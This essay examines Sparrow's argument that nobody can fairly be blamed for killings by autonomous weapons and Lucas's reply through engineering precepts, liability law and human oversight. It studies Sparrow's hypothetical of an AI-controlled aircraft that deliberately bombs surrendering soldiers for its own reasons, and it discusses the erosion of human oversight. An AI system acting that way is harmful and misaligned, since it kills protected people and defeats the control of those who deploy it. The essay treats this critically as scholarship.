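# George R. Lucas Jr. and Robert Sparrow on who is responsible when autonomous weapons kill

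## Sparrow's argument that no one can fairly be blamed

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. Simple ones already exist. According to a United Nations report cited by Miller (2025), a Kargu-2 drone, once activated, tracked and attacked soldiers in Libya in 2020 with no human intervening. Armed forces want such weapons largely because machines can take risks that their soldiers would otherwise face. The moral debate about them includes whether they would make wars more likely, whether they could tell a fighter from a civilian, and who is to blame when they kill people they should not have killed.

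Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that once a weapon is autonomous enough, nobody can fairly be blamed for its killings, so using it would be unjust. George R. Lucas Jr., a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Academy and the Naval Postgraduate School, replied that machines are products and that the people who design, build and use them can be held responsible under existing law.

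Both men write within just war theory, which separates the question of whether a country may go to war from the question of how its forces may fight. The rules on fighting are called *jus in bello* (roughly, "justice in war"). Miller lists their main principles as military necessity, proportionality and discrimination. These require that force serve a military purpose, that the harm to civilians not be excessive compared with what the attack gains, and that nobody deliberately target civilians. The law of armed conflict turns these principles into binding rules and also protects soldiers who surrender.

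People use "responsible" in at least three senses: causing harm, being to blame for it, and owing compensation for it. A volcano can be responsible for deaths in the first sense, but nobody blames it. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, illustrate the difference between blame and compensation with a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate. The company knows of the risk and may do nothing wrong in selling a drug that is valuable overall, yet it may still owe those patients compensation. Sparrow's argument is about moral and legal blame, so a government would not meet his demand just by paying the families of the dead.

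### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers. The soldiers have laid down their weapons, clearly shown that they want to surrender, and pose no threat. The aircraft acts with full knowledge of the situation and the likely consequences, and there is no targeting error or confusion in its orders. It also has reasons for the attack. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wanted to frighten other enemy troops, test its weapons, or avenge robot "comrades" destroyed in battle. None of these reasons justifies the killing, and a human pilot who did the same would be charged with a war crime.

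Sparrow adds in a note that the robot need not want revenge, a detail that makes the case look like science fiction. Its reasons might result from weighing goals that a military could well program in, such as preserving its own forces or attacking enemy morale.

Sparrow also says explicitly that his argument does not cover most weapons sold as "autonomous". He thinks a missile that finds its own way to a target raises no new moral question. His concern is with machines that act on something like beliefs, desires and values of their own, which they can revise as they learn. In the interview *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, he compared these cases. When a remotely piloted drone kills, he said, the person at the controls does the killing. A machine that merely reacts to its surroundings, however clever its computer, is comparable to a landmine, and responsibility lies with whoever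 laid it, ordered it laid or designed it. His argument applies only when people would want to say that the robot itself decided to kill, and he said that no military robot of the time came anywhere near that.

### The steps, and the reasons for them

In outline the argument runs:

1. A war is just only if someone can rightly answer, morally and in law, for the deaths that occur in it.
2. If the nature of a weapon typically makes this impossible, using the weapon is wrong.
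3. When an autonomous weapon chooses to kill, the candidates are its designers, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
4. The designers could neither predict nor control the choice, so blaming them is unfair.
5. The officer's orders did not determine the choice, so blaming the officer is unfair too.
6. Nobody can punish the machine, so it makes no sense to blame the machine.
7. Using such weapons in war is therefore wrong.

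Sparrow means his argument as an objection in principle. Robillard, who disputes the objection, rightly distinguishes it in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017) from worries about proliferation or abuse by states, which better policy might remove.

The demand that someone answer for each death rests mainly on respect. Sparrow holds that killing people without anyone taking responsibility for the decision treats them as vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds a practical reason: courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the culprits. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame. But he condemns a way of fighting that routinely leaves nobody to blame, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

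Sparrow concedes that the designers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it anyway takes on the responsibility. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may come to make choices that depend as much on that experience as on its original programming. Sparrow argues that blaming the programmers at that point would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

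Sparrow concedes that the commanding officer could be held responsible if a weapon's autonomy meant only that it was somewhat unpredictable. Gunners who fire long-range artillery know that shells can land off target, and their commander answers for the people those shells kill. But Sparrow thinks autonomy means more than unpredictability. Militaries advertise these weapons as smarter and more reliable than ordinary ones because the weapons choose their own targets. If they really do choose, an officer who takes the blame is taking it for the weapon's decisions.

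The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that to be responsible is to be a fit object of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. He denies that docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. If it turned out that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged the robot they punished. A machine that passed this test would be a moral person, and sending it to die in place of a soldier would save nothing of moral importance. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever pass, though he does not try to prove it. He also allows in a note that punishment aimed at reforming the offender may not require suffering. Lucas, who holds that machines cannot commit war crimes at all, does not object to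 ruling the machine out.

Sparrow uses child soldiers to show how there could be a killing for which neither the killer nor anyone else can fairly be blamed. Children make their own decisions, and the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. Yet children do not understand the moral weight of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. They fall between tools, whose users are responsible for what the tools do, and adults, who are responsible for their own actions. Sparrow expects intelligent weapons to become too autonomous to count as tools but, for the foreseeable future, not to become responsible for their actions as adults are.

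The conclusion he draws is narrower than the flat prohibition in the paper's abstract. An army can always decide that the commanding officer will answer for whatever the machine does. The price is that the officer will sometimes take the whole blame for acts that he or she could not control. So deploying such weapons, Sparrow concludes, is "unfair either to potential casualties in the theatre of war" or else to the officer whom the army makes answer for their use. In the interview he went on to say which unfairness he would choose if it came to that. Armies that field these machines must impose strict liability on commanders, meaning liability without proof of fault. He compared this with present practice, in which an officer whose troops disobey is partly excused if he or she took every feasible step to prevent it, and the blame passes down to the troops. With machines it would have nowhere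 to go. (His later *Robots and respect* (2016) argues instead from respect for the humanity of enemies.)

### Where the term "responsibility gap" comes from

Writers now use the term "responsibility gap" for this situation, in which a machine causes a wrongful harm and no person can fairly be blamed. They often credit the idea to Sparrow, but *Killer Robots* does not contain the phrase. Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, introduced it in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*. His examples are mostly civilian and include an elevator that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, a program that wrongly diagnoses lung cancer, and a robot dog that runs into a child.

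Sparrow's argument is easily confused with Matthias's, but it requires the machine to have ends of its own, or something close to that. Matthias requires only that the machine keep learning while in use, because its makers then cannot fully predict or correct its behavior, and some errors are unavoidable as it learns. The two also disagree about what to do. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic and wants law and moral practice to adapt, whereas Sparrow would rather do without the weapons.

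### Why Sparrow expects human oversight to fail

Sparrow accepts that having a human approve every attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. In 2002 he asked about this with the program manager of Future Combat Systems, a US Army project for a largely robotic ground force, who was quick to insist that humans would approve any use of lethal force.

He doubts that such assurances can last. Combat keeps getting faster, especially in the air, and at some point people will not have enough time to make decisions. Human approval also depends on a communications link. Enemies can jam it, terrain and weather can interrupt it, and an attack on the network could disable a whole robot force at once. Once one country fields weapons without this weakness, its rivals have a strong reason to do the same. In the interview, Sparrow called the promise that a human will always be in control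 a "politically expedient fiction" and mentioned missions, such as long-range anti-submarine warfare, in which human control is not possible.

Sparrow also does not think that giving a human the final decision always solves the problem. *Killer Robots* describes research on cockpit displays in which a computer interprets the radar data and shows the pilot icons marked as friend or foe. A pilot who fires because of a wrong icon has made a decision, but only on the basis of the computer's earlier decision that the target was a foe.

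The pressure Sparrow described is real. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, reports that competition with China has led US planners to see hesitation itself as a dangerous weakness, as each side tries to act faster than humans can react. But Filler thinks the danger comes from commanders who use these systems as a pretext for giving up their own judgment, not from machines that acquire moral standing. This suggests that Sparrow moves rather quickly from the loss of human oversight to machines with ends of their own, since oversight can disappear long before any machine has such ends. On Sparrow's own account, a drone that attacks whatever matches a stored image, with nobody watching, is a kind of landmine, and the people who sent it remain responsible.

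### Does autonomy clear everyone else?

The argument so far depends on the premise that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. In a note, Sparrow calls this "an oversimplification" and admits that others can share responsibility by creating the circumstances in which the agent acts or by helping. This is a large admission, because it means that autonomy alone cannot clear the officer. Someone who hires a killer is guilty of murder even though the killer could have refused, and neither person's guilt reduces the other's. The admission does not defeat Sparrow's argument, however, because his officer wanted a lawful mission, while the person who hires a killer wants the victim dead.

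Lack of control cannot be the whole explanation either, because Sparrow holds the artillery commander responsible for a stray shell even though the commander has no control over where it lands. The difference must come from the special sense in which an autonomous machine "could" have attacked something else, but Sparrow says only that this sense must remain "somewhat mysterious". I think this is the weakest point in the paper.

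 It is also where most of the weight falls.

Sparrow states the premise for fully autonomous agents, who choose their own ends, but he places his robots below that level. He therefore needs a stronger claim, that even partial autonomy frees the people behind the machine from blame, and his only real support for it is the example of child soldiers. Simpson and Müller accept that children sometimes kill without anyone being fully responsible. They cite the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-olds in 1993, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But they hold Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around northern Uganda, responsible for the killings those children carried out, along with his adult lieutenants. In their view, handing a dangerous tool to someone not yet competent to use it is negligent, as it would be to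 give a learner the car keys and stay at home.

One possible answer, from Sparrow's interview, is that whoever conscripts children seems to be responsible for conscripting them but not for what they then do in battle. This is hard to believe of Kony, who armed children so that they would kill, but easier to believe of an officer who had good reason to trust a machine. The difference is how much each man could have foreseen, and the child's or machine's degree of autonomy matters mainly because it affects how much he could foresee.

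Miller applies this reasoning to autonomous weapons. If politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon's behavior was unpredictable and might cost innocent lives, but deployed it anyway, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Sparrow could reply that knowing something may go wrong is not the same as knowing that an aircraft may massacre prisoners. The reply has some force, but only for killings that nobody had reason to expect, by a machine that its makers had tested properly and its officer had used as intended. How many killings fit that description depends on how much testing and caution people can reasonably demand before such a weapon leaves the factory.

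## Lucas's answer about engineers and manufacturers

Lucas answers that question with eleven "precepts" for the people who design, make, buy and use unmanned weapons. He sets them out in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013), an essay in the *Utah Law Review*, and offers them as "soft law", standards that people in a field agree to follow without a statute or treaty behind them. He thinks the debate has spent too long on whether machines could ever reason morally. He argues that militaries need machines that are safe, reliable and lawful, and that engineers who cannot build them should stop until they can.

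Lucas agrees with Sparrow that nobody can hold the machine itself accountable, because it has no beliefs, intentions or desires. He denies that this matters. He says a "regulatory and criminal regime" already exists for people and organizations that are reckless or criminally negligent in designing, making or using such systems.

The only source he cites for this is an article he had co-written two years earlier, Marchant, Allenby and colleagues' *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*. It is an odd choice, because the passage he cites lists restrictions in arms-control treaties, including those on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and blinding lasers, and doesn't cover negligent engineers. Elsewhere in the article, he and his ten co-authors call the existing governance of military robots "wholly inadequate to the task" and decline to take a position on whether Sparrow is right.

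In a footnote in the 2013 essay, Lucas mentions "the largely discredited objection that machines cannot be held accountable". He is writing about Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist who had proposed that international law class lethal autonomous weapons with rape and biological weapons as evil in themselves, though the phrase sounds like a dismissal of Sparrow. Lucas does not say who discredited the objection. He says himself that machines are not accountable, so he must mean that their lack of accountability is no reason to condemn them, a claim Sparrow disputes.

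### The Arkin test and the duties of makers

Lucas calls his central standard the Arkin test, after Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who thinks robots could one day obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. A machine passes if its makers can show that it obeys that law, and its rules of engagement, at least as reliably as humans do in similar circumstances. Lucas compares this to the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if its behavior is indistinguishable from a human's. He admits that calling this a test of robot "morality" is a little misleading, because it measures only compliance with law. If a machine passes, armed forces may lawfully use it alongside soldiers or in their place. If it is expected to both reduce the risk to soldiers and improve compliance, Lucas thinks armed forces are morally required to use it.

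The hope that machines could pass has some basis. Marchant and colleagues repeat Arkin's reasons. A robot need not shoot first to protect itself, and it feels neither fear nor anger. Its designers could also build it to avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to interpret new information to fit what they already expect. That tendency may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

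Precepts 7 to 10 turn the test into duties. Precept 7 is about due care, the testing and design effort that people can reasonably demand from those who make a dangerous product. Developers who follow the precepts in good faith, which requires at least rigorous testing, do nothing legally or morally wrong. Precept 10 also requires testers to quantify in advance how well humans perform in the conditions where the weapon will operate. The weapon must then match or beat those benchmarks.

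Precept 8 concerns product liability, a maker's legal duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product, in some cases without proof of fault. It covers errors that "might reasonably and randomly be expected to occur" in spite of due care, and it requires full and fair compensation for wrongful death, injury or damage. (Lucas refers the reader to Precept 6 for the definition of due care. This is a slip: the definition is in Precept 7, and Precept 6 is about human oversight.)

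Precept 9 concerns criminal negligence, a failure of care so serious that the law punishes it as a crime. Lucas applies it to makers who skip safety tests, falsify the results, willfully disregard the precepts, or are ignorant of things they should know. He wants the penalties to include trial at the International Criminal Court, and execution in countries that have the death penalty. Precept 11 requires everyone involved, including procurement officials, to attend a seminar of at least eight hours on the precepts, so that it is hard for them to plead ignorance. Developers, makers and users must also sign a copy of the precepts.

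### The surrendering soldiers under Lucas's rules

Lucas does not apply these precepts to Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. If a reader applies them, the result depends on why the aircraft attacked.

Suppose that a sensor failed at random and the aircraft never detected the white flags, although its makers had tested it fully and honestly. Under Precept 8, the makers owe compensation, but nobody is to blame. This need not trouble Sparrow much, since he accepts that accidents happen in war. Simpson and Müller also argue that some lethal malfunctions are permissible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* illustrates their reasoning with a bridge that engineers correctly built to withstand the worst rain in 500 years. If heavy traffic and the worst rain in 1,000 years bring it down, the engineers are not to blame.

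Suppose the manufacturer knew the aircraft often missed white flags and falsified the test results. Precept 9 applies, and Sparrow would agree, because he concedes that negligent designers are to blame. Marchant and colleagues would go further, since they think a civilian programmer who never wrote code to recognize a flag of truce might be liable. The programmer could not call the situation unforeseeable, because Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island raised makeshift white flags to an unarmed American drone in the 1991 Gulf War.

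Sparrow's own example is much harder for Lucas. In it, an aircraft that has been honestly and thoroughly tested recognizes that soldiers are surrendering and bombs them anyway, for reasons of its own. Nobody was negligent, so Precept 9 does not apply. Precept 8 fits badly, because an attack made for a reason is not a random error. Lucas could insist that the attack must be a malfunction, since on his definition machines have no reasons. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), which draws on Lucas, likewise says that weapons "can only malfunction or make mistakes". That is a fair description of today's weapons, but it replaces Sparrow's example with a different one. Even if Sparrow accepted this change, the families would receive money and nobody would be to blame, which is the outcome he predicted.

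An aircraft that killed prisoners exactly as often as human pilots do would pass the Arkin test, because the test's benchmark is human performance. Yet a pilot who bombs prisoners can go to prison for it, while the aircraft's makers, if they took due care, would only have to pay. An air force could therefore replace its pilots with machines and, with no rise in the number of massacres, have far fewer people answering for them. The Gradient makes a related point about human soldiers. A battalion's training might make it safer for civilians than any before it, but if one of its members commits a war crime, the battalion's good record does not settle whether that soldier deserves blame. The same would be true of a machine that really made choices.

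Machines that learn are even harder to test. Marchant and colleagues observe that if engineers could adequately predict what a robot would do, they would arguably just program it to do that instead of having it learn. Tests before deployment also don't cover what the machine later learns in the field.

Lucas's most promising answer is that nobody should release such an aircraft. If its makers cannot rule out that it will act on reasons of its own, they have not shown it to be reliable, and releasing it is a failure of due care. Sparrow's case then becomes one of negligence, with people to blame. This fits Lucas's advice that engineers who cannot meet the standard should stop. But it sets a stricter standard than the Arkin test, which a machine can pass while still doing terrible things as often as humans do. With this answer, Lucas also reaches Sparrow's practical conclusion that nobody should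 use the weapons Sparrow had in mind.

### Engineers' professional duties

Lucas's other writings suggest that he would accept the stricter standard. "Engineering, Ethics, and Industry", a chapter also from 2013, comes closer to Sparrow's problem than the *Utah Law Review* essay does. According to The Gradient, Lucas notes there that most theorists find the idea of punishing robots "utterly ludicrous". He treats the worry that there would be nobody to punish as an "admittedly-formidable" design problem that engineers and programmers should have to address. He therefore accepts that the problem is difficult but, unlike Sparrow, does not treat it as a reason to reject the weapon.

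The chapter, as quoted on the Blog of the APA, makes morality and legality the responsibility "of the system as a whole, not solely its machine components". The system includes people, so this moves responsibility off the machine. But it leaves open Sparrow's question of which of those people should answer for a given death.

The chapter is more definite about ignorance. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Drones in the Crosshairs* (2013), a review of the book containing the chapter, quotes Lucas as calling it "professionally inexcusable" for military roboticists to remain unaware of research on these moral problems or uninvolved in it. This matters for Precept 9 because the more an engineer ought to know, the more often ignorance is culpable, and the fewer killings there are for which nobody is to blame. Lucas's *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies* (2023) continues in this direction,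 basing the duty to avoid reckless endangerment and criminal negligence on the norms of the engineering and military professions.

He also has more constrained machines in mind than Sparrow does. Lucas's *Automated warfare*, which calls *Killer Robots* the "inaugural essay" in the field, describes an unmanned submarine tracking an enemy vessel that flees into a protected marine sanctuary. A human captain would have to contact headquarters or break off the pursuit, and engineers can fairly easily program the submarine to do the same. Lucas calls such missions "highly scripted". In a talk at Santa Clara University, summarized in the Markkula Center's *Can a machine have a conscience?*, he said that strong artificial intelligence would probably be unpredictable, and that he would not want to give his robot vacuum cleaner a pistol.

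### Whether victims can sue

Lucas's precepts are proposals, but he also makes a factual claim, that the law can already deal with negligent makers. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic tested this claim in *Mind the Gap* (2015), mainly against American law. They reasoned that victims who fail in such a plaintiff-friendly system are unlikely to do better elsewhere.

The government is the obvious defendant, and it is almost out of reach. Nobody can sue the United States over policy choices, which probably include the choice of weapons, over combat activities in wartime, or over harm that arises in a foreign country. The families of the passengers on the airliner that the *Vincennes* destroyed lost on the combat exception. Manufacturers share much of this protection. Under a rule that American lawyers trace to *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a Supreme Court decision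 of 1988, a contractor is immune if three things are true:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications for the weapon;
- the weapon conformed to them;
- the contractor did not hide a danger that it knew of and the government did not.

American courts had also extended the combat exception to contractors. The maker of the air-defense weapon on the *Vincennes* escaped a lawsuit that way.

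That second protection is now much weaker. In 2016 a suicide bomber employed by the contractor Fluor attacked an American base in Afghanistan and wounded a soldier, Winston Hencely, who sued the company for negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) reports that on April 22, 2026 the Court voted 6–3 to let his suit proceed. Hencely accused Fluor of supervising the bomber poorly, contrary to the military's instructions, and the majority held that *Boyle* does not protect a contractor who departs from instructions. According to the Court's summary of *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a combat setting blocks a lawsuit only where the conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own". The dissenters warned that such suits would bring military judgments into court and interfere with the government's ability to wage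 war. Congress could still restore the broader immunity by statute.

Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* reports that, in practice, plaintiffs must show a gap between what the government wanted and what the company did. Falsified tests are such a gap, so they would leave a manufacturer with little protection. A random fault might qualify if the faulty sensor fell short of the approved specification, but probably not if the weakness lay in a design the government had approved. Sparrow's aircraft is the worst case for a plaintiff, because if the government ordered a machine that learns and chooses, and received one, the machine conforms to its specification. American law is therefore least likely to compensate anyone when a careful manufacturer has delivered what the customer ordered, and Lucas wrote Precept 8 for careful manufacturers.

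A plaintiff who overcame immunity would still have to prove a defect. Human Rights Watch found that courts had apparently not applied the law of manufacturing defects to software. A civilian's death does not prove that a weapon malfunctioned, because the law of armed conflict tolerates some incidental civilian deaths. This is less of a problem in the case of the surrendering soldiers, because a lawfully designed weapon would not target them. Plaintiffs who challenge the design itself need expensive experts and a safer alternative to compare it with, which may not exist for a new kind of weapon. Most victims would also be poor and far away, and they would face a government that can plead state secrets.

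### Crimes without intent, and "war torts"

Criminal law is no easier to use. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof points out that a war crime requires a willful act, which courts usually take to mean an intentional or reckless act. A person is reckless if they accept the possibility of a result without being certain of it. Ordinary negligence is not enough. An engineer who falsifies a safety test could well count as reckless, but most of the engineers Lucas calls culpably ignorant would not, so Precept 9 goes beyond existing law by making them war criminals. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty is generally stricter still, requiring both intent and knowledge. Lucas's alternative, domestic prosecution for criminal negligence, depends on each country's law and its willingness to try its own weapons makers.

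Other writers have proposed ways to fill this space. Geoffrey Corn, for example, would hold the officials who procure a weapon responsible for what it does. Crootof replies that such schemes all amount to a new crime of negligence. She thinks criminal law should not punish anyone when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

She proposes that states pay instead. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which the state that used the weapon is responsible, whether or not any individual committed a crime. She argues for strict liability, modeled on the accident law that developed during the Industrial Revolution, when factories and railways injured many people whom nobody had meant to hurt. This would serve the purpose of Precept 8 better than product liability can, because victims would not have to find a defect or overcome a contractor's immunity. The obstacle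 is political, since international law has almost no law of torts and states have shown little interest in creating one. Governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have come into force.

### Whether compensation can replace blame

Crootof's plan would not provide the blame that Sparrow demands, even if states adopted it, because a state can pay compensation without admitting fault. Human Rights Watch makes the same objection to no-fault compensation, which some countries use for vaccine injuries. It argues that accountability also involves deterrence, moral blame, and recognition by the offender and society that the victim was wronged.

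Lucas's best reply builds on Sparrow's claim that we owe it to our enemies that "someone should accept responsibility for their deaths". One can accept responsibility without deserving blame. A manufacturer and a defense ministry could put their names to the benchmarks and test results, investigate each unlawful killing, tell the victim's family what went wrong, and pay compensation. That would meet much of what Sparrow asks for on behalf of grieving relatives. If everyone took due care, insisting on a culprit as well would mean punishing an innocent person, which Sparrow also thinks is unfair.

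Lucas's reply is convincing for rare accidents and weaker for common ones. Crootof cites the theory of "normal accidents", according to which complex and tightly connected systems will fail sooner or later however careful their operators are. Makers who sell thousands of such weapons can expect some unlawful killings without knowing when or where they will happen, as Lucas concedes with his phrase "reasonably and randomly be expected to occur". Sparrow condemns a way of fighting that *routinely* leaves nobody to blame, and a steady number of deaths for which compensation is paid could amount to that. An engineer can estimate that number, but the armed forces decide whether to send the weapon out knowing it.

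## Lucas's answer about commanders and operators

Under Lucas's Precept 6, nobody may delegate the decision to attack with lethal force "solely to an unmanned system in the absence of human oversight". The human operators in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, also may not give up their accountability for the attack.

Lucas credits the idea to someone on the other side of the debate, "Robert Asaro", meaning Peter Asaro, a philosopher who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with Sparrow and two others. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, quote a demand from the committee's 2010 workshop in Berlin that at least one human be "personally responsible and legally accountable for the decision and its foreseeable consequences". Lucas's version has no word like "foreseeable", so it seems to make operators answer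 even for what they could not have expected, which Sparrow thinks is unfair.

Sparrow's argument depends on a weapon that attacks without supervision, and Precept 6 prohibits that weapon. But the precept does not refute his prediction that human oversight will not last, because it only forbids the outcome he expects.

Lucas also leaves "oversight" undefined. An officer who approves each target provides it, but an officer who watches forty aircraft and can call any of them off, or one who approved the mission that morning, may also provide it. His other precepts support the looser readings. Precept 4 requires armed forces to use whatever means are expected to produce the closest compliance with the law. If tests showed that a machine complied better when its supervisors could not interfere, Precept 4 would support removing the supervisors, which Precept 6 would forbid. Lucas does not say which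 precept should prevail.

### The submarine and the marine sanctuary

The unmanned submarine in *Automated warfare* shows the kind of autonomy Lucas has in mind. Lucas sets the story near the Senkaku islands, which Japan and China both claim. A crewed American vessel serves as the command center for several unmanned underwater vehicles, which search, report what they find, and carry on or return. One of them finds an adversary's submarine surveying the ocean floor for mining and follows it as far as a marine sanctuary administered by a third country, where the unmanned vehicle must ask headquarters or stop.

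Lucas uses "highly scripted" to mean that people have decided in advance what the vehicle will do in the situations they foresaw, and have programmed it to stop or request instructions when it reaches a legal limit. The vehicle does not work out for itself what it ought to do. According to the Markkula Center's summary of his Santa Clara talk, he said that armed forces were very unlikely to give robots more authority than human commanders have in the field.

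In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013), Lucas and three colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School described how to build such a vehicle, with software modeled on a submarine's crew. The lowest layer does the work of the sailors who steer. The middle layer, like the officers on watch, handles navigation and sonar and detects when the vehicle is about to break a rule. The top layer takes the captain's place. The only information it receives is whether a task has succeeded or failed, which it uses to select the next one.

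In their sample mission, the vehicle searches one area, takes a sample there if the search succeeds, searches a second area, meets another vehicle and returns to base. The mission can unfold in only eighteen ways, counting the return as a step that can also fail, so a person can rehearse them all beforehand. Ethical rules are conditions on each task, and breaking one counts as failing the task.

A commander can therefore answer for the vehicle. The commander can read the orders, check every branch and approve them, and can then "reasonably assume legal accountability for any errors in mission orders". Brutzman and colleagues offer this as a reply to criticism of autonomous weapons, citing *Killer Robots* as an example. It is a good reply for the vehicle they describe, because its orders determine what it does, and Sparrow excuses the officer on the grounds that the orders did not determine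 what the machine chose.

The reply is less convincing for machines that have to recognize people. In the rehearsals, a person types "yes" or "no" to the questions that sensors will have to answer at sea. The team also ran missions in a simulated ocean, which tests more of the software but not the real sensors. A vehicle can determine from its position and a chart whether it is outside a sanctuary. Whether a group of soldiers is surrendering is also a yes-or-no question, but a machine may well get it wrong. The team chose an easy environment, with few civilians underwater. Nobody in Lucas's story is deciding whether to kill, and the worst likely results are a trespass and a lost submarine.

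Asking headquarters for instructions can also be difficult, as Lucas conceded in a later article with Sparrow, *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas 2016). They point out that any emission can reveal a submersible's presence and location, and conclude that an effective unmanned submersible must be able to operate autonomously. A vehicle that cannot safely contact headquarters can still stop. That is acceptable on a surveillance mission, but a navy at war may not want a weapon that stops whenever it would need to ask for instructions, and would be tempted to loosen the script.

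### Command responsibility, and why Lucas cannot use it

Brutzman and colleagues say that officers who approve a doubtful mission assume "command responsibility" for it. In law the term has a narrower meaning. It is the rule that makes commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. The best-known precedent is the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed after the Second World War for failing to stop his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. According to Human Rights Watch, a prosecutor has to prove four things:

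- a subordinate committed a crime;
- the commander knew of the crime or had reason to know of it;
- the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it;
- the commander had effective control over the subordinate.

A machine fits badly under every heading. A crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act. A machine has no state of mind, so it commits no crime that the commander could have failed to prevent. Lucas can hardly dispute this, since he says that machines cannot commit war crimes.

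Commanders are liable for failing to investigate only if they had information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful attack would put commanders on notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. This might be easier to judge for machines than for people, because identical software is likely to repeat its mistakes, whereas one soldier's crime reveals little about the rest of the platoon. Commanders would have no warning, though, until someone had suffered the first mistake. A human soldier is still guilty of a crime that no commander could have expected, but with a machine there is what Human Rights Watch calls an "accountability-free period" until commanders have had a warning.

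Prevention and effective control raise the same difficulty. The weapons' speed leaves a commander little time to call off an attack. Communications may fail, and only specialists may be able to reprogram the machine. Human Rights Watch adds that judges who know little about robotics might hesitate to reject a commander's claim that an attack was unforeseeable. Punishing the machine makes no sense, but a commander could ground every machine of the same type until engineers had corrected the fault. That might prevent more crimes than jailing one soldier would, though nobody would have been held responsible for the first deaths.

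Commanders are also directly responsible for what they plan, order or do themselves, including their choice of weapon. An officer who sends a machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians into a crowded market, intending it to kill whoever is there, personally commits a crime. The prosecutor does not have to show that the machine was a subordinate or that it did anything criminal. Lucas has to rely on this direct responsibility, whatever it is called in his co-authored paper, because he thinks of the machine as equipment and Precept 6 treats the attack as something the human operators carry out.

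Direct responsibility avoids the four problems but raises the problem of intent, as Precept 9 did for makers. Human Rights Watch argues that people who deploy a robot are directly responsible for its crimes only if they meant to commit a crime with it. Even if courts accepted recklessness instead of intent, an officer who sent a well-tested machine on a lawful mission would not have intended murder or acted recklessly.

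Read strictly, though, Precept 6 prohibits much the same weapons that Human Rights Watch wants to ban, because Human Rights Watch excludes from its definition of a fully autonomous weapon any machine whose operator can review and veto each target. Lucas and Human Rights Watch disagree mainly about whether to write the prohibition into a treaty. Lucas dismissed the treaty that the organization called for in 2012 as unenforceable and likely to hold back useful robots, such as those for disaster relief.

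### Schieman's case for treating the weapon as a tool

The philosopher Kevin Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, defends a position close to Lucas's and works out the commander's part in more detail. He asks who bears the blame that would normally fall on the soldier who did the killing. He argues that human soldiers always share responsibility with those who direct them, because they kill for ends that a political community has set. No soldier would therefore count as autonomous if, as Sparrow says, autonomous action cleared everyone else of blame.

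Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq who took part in the rape of a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her, her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived his criminal record to enlist him. Before the murders, he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he listed this as his only interest on a mental-health form. Schieman holds that Green's superiors were to blame for leaving him armed, and would have been negligent even if he had never killed anyone. Schieman thinks a commander's central duty is to judge whether soldiers are fit to kill lawfully, and that the same duty covers machines that fight well but cannot recognize what matters morally.

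The example does not fully support Schieman's argument. Green's superiors had repeated warnings, while Sparrow's officer has none. And if the superiors would have been just as negligent had Green never killed anyone, then they are to blame for negligence, and Green is still to blame for the murders themselves. If a machine took Green's place, no one would bear the blame for the killings themselves.

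Schieman's answer is that a tool never had a share. He compares future weapons to Captor, an American undersea mine of the 1970s that launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Captor could make mistakes, as every system does. The navy controlled the risk by choosing where and when to lay it, and was responsible for those choices. The Aegis system, which defends warships against missiles and aircraft, is a more recent case. It can fire automatically, but the navy generally reserves that mode for last-ditch defense at close range, and at longer ranges a person decides. (A person's decision is no guarantee. The *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship, and its captain authorized the shots that destroyed the airliner.)

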